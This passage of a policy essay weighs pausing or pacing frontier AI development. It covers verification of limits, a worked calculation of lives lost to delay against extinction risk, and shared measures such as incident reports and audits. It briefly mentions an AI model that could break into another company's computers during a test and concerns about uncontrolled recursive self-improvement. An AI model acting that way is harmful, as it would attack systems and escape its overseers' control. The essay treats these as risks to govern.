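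The best precedent for this view is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door for officials and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later government decisions reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Restrictions on AI models would be similarly hard to enforce, because people can copy both encryption programs and AI models at almost no cost. The dangers are not similar, because encryption software could help a criminal hide but could not break into another company's computers during a test.

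### When only the careful stop

Bill Gates objected in 2023 that a pause would not help if only some developers observed it, because careless developers would catch up with or overtake the careful ones who stopped. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a company that holds back can also lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals.

The objection that pausing lets rivals take the lead is strong against a long pause by one company or country. It is weaker against a short pause, because a developer that is four months ahead can stop for three months and still be ahead. The objection also supports agreements that bind everyone, provided each party can check that the others comply.

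Arms control suggests that some limits on AI would be much harder to verify than others. The treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. A limit on the number of AI chips would be comparatively easy to verify, like the bans in that treaty. A limit on the speed of self-improvement would be more like a ban on underground tests, since The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would have to work inside the companies, and China and the United States seem unlikely to both allow that soon.

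"Pacing" is meant to avoid the drawbacks of a pause by adjusting the speed of development to how well society is coping. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks this is usefully different from stopping and then resuming in a worse position, but complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Until someone defines it, nobody can judge its benefits or drawbacks.

### What a year of delay would cost

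If AI leads to new medicines, some people will die because those medicines arrive late. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called such deaths "a form of murder". The argument came up again after Amodei's proposal, when ChinaTalk's podcast episode *ModelTalk* discussed what an 18-month pause would mean for cancer cures.

A simple calculation allows a comparison with the risk. Let B be the number of lives that a year's delay would cost, N the number that a catastrophe would take, and d the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of that catastrophe. Delay saves lives on balance if:

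d × N > B

Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would move all the benefits back by a year, so about 3 million more people would die. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of that catastrophe by more than 3 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.0375 percentage points.

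| Illustrative assumption | Lives lost to a year's delay | Fall in risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents 5% of deaths, and the catastrophe is extinction | 3 million | 0.0375 points |
| AI prevents 50% of deaths instead | 30 million | 0.375 points |
| Existing models provide four fifths of the benefit during the delay | 0.6 million | 0.0075 points |
| The catastrophe kills 80 million people, not everyone | 3 million | 3.75 points |

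The third row reflects 80,000 Hours' reply that companies could stop building stronger models while everyone kept using the current ones. The last row shows how much the case for delay depends on the risk of extinction, since few people could claim that waiting a year would lower the risk of a smaller disaster by almost four percentage points.

The case for a year's delay depends more on how much it lowers the risk of extinction than on the size of the medical benefit lost. Even if AI would prevent every death, lowering that risk by 0.75 percentage points would justify the delay. For someone who puts the total risk at 5%, as the median AI researcher did in one survey, the year would have to remove less than a hundredth of it. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would have to remove about a tenth. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the delay may raise the risk of extinction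 as well as postpone medical advances that would save lives.

This calculation counts only people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counted the vast number who might live later, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. People who give no weight to those who may never exist will reject that result, but their objection doesn't apply to the figures in the table.

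Narayanan and Kapoor object to weighing these risks by probability, because nobody has a record of similar events or a reliable model from which to estimate the probabilities. They add that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. The first objection is a good reason to doubt any precise figure, but it applies equally to confident claims about cures lost to regulation. The second is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a reporting rule. It is less persuasive when waiting for evidence could lead to extinction, which, unlike a bad law, cannot be reversed.

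Precaution can kill people. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close nuclear reactors caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced them. The reactors were already running, so the economists knew what Germany had given up. The case is therefore a good argument against banning an AI tool that already helps doctors, but it is weak evidence of what would be lost by delaying a model whose abilities nobody knows.

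### Measures both sides could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor list "no regret" policies, which would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. These include compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. People who fear loss of control want most of the same policies.

The response to the Hugging Face attack showed wide agreement on the need to report incidents. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown University asked OpenAI for far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". Hugging Face's chief executive also wanted the details, as well as $100 million worth of computing power for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). A reporting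 rule should cover internal tests as well as released products, or it would miss attacks like this one.

Stronger defences should be equally easy to agree on. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security checks in hospitals and power companies, and require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening works whether a customer learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. For people who care mainly about competition between countries, RAND argues that a nation keeps more of AI's benefits if it loses less to accidents and misuse.

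The two sides also partly agree on audits. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's second essay on pacing proposes risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency and audits but would probably reject the speed limit. The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage cautiously. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they say governments should be ready to change course.

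Governments could decide in advance what would make them introduce stricter rules. Makrehchi suggests watching whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm or whether harm grows faster than oversight. For example, a regulator could track serious incidents per million agent tasks and tighten the rules if the rate doubled in a year despite regular audits. It would have to check a sample of companies' logs itself, because a rise might only mean that companies were reporting more honestly.
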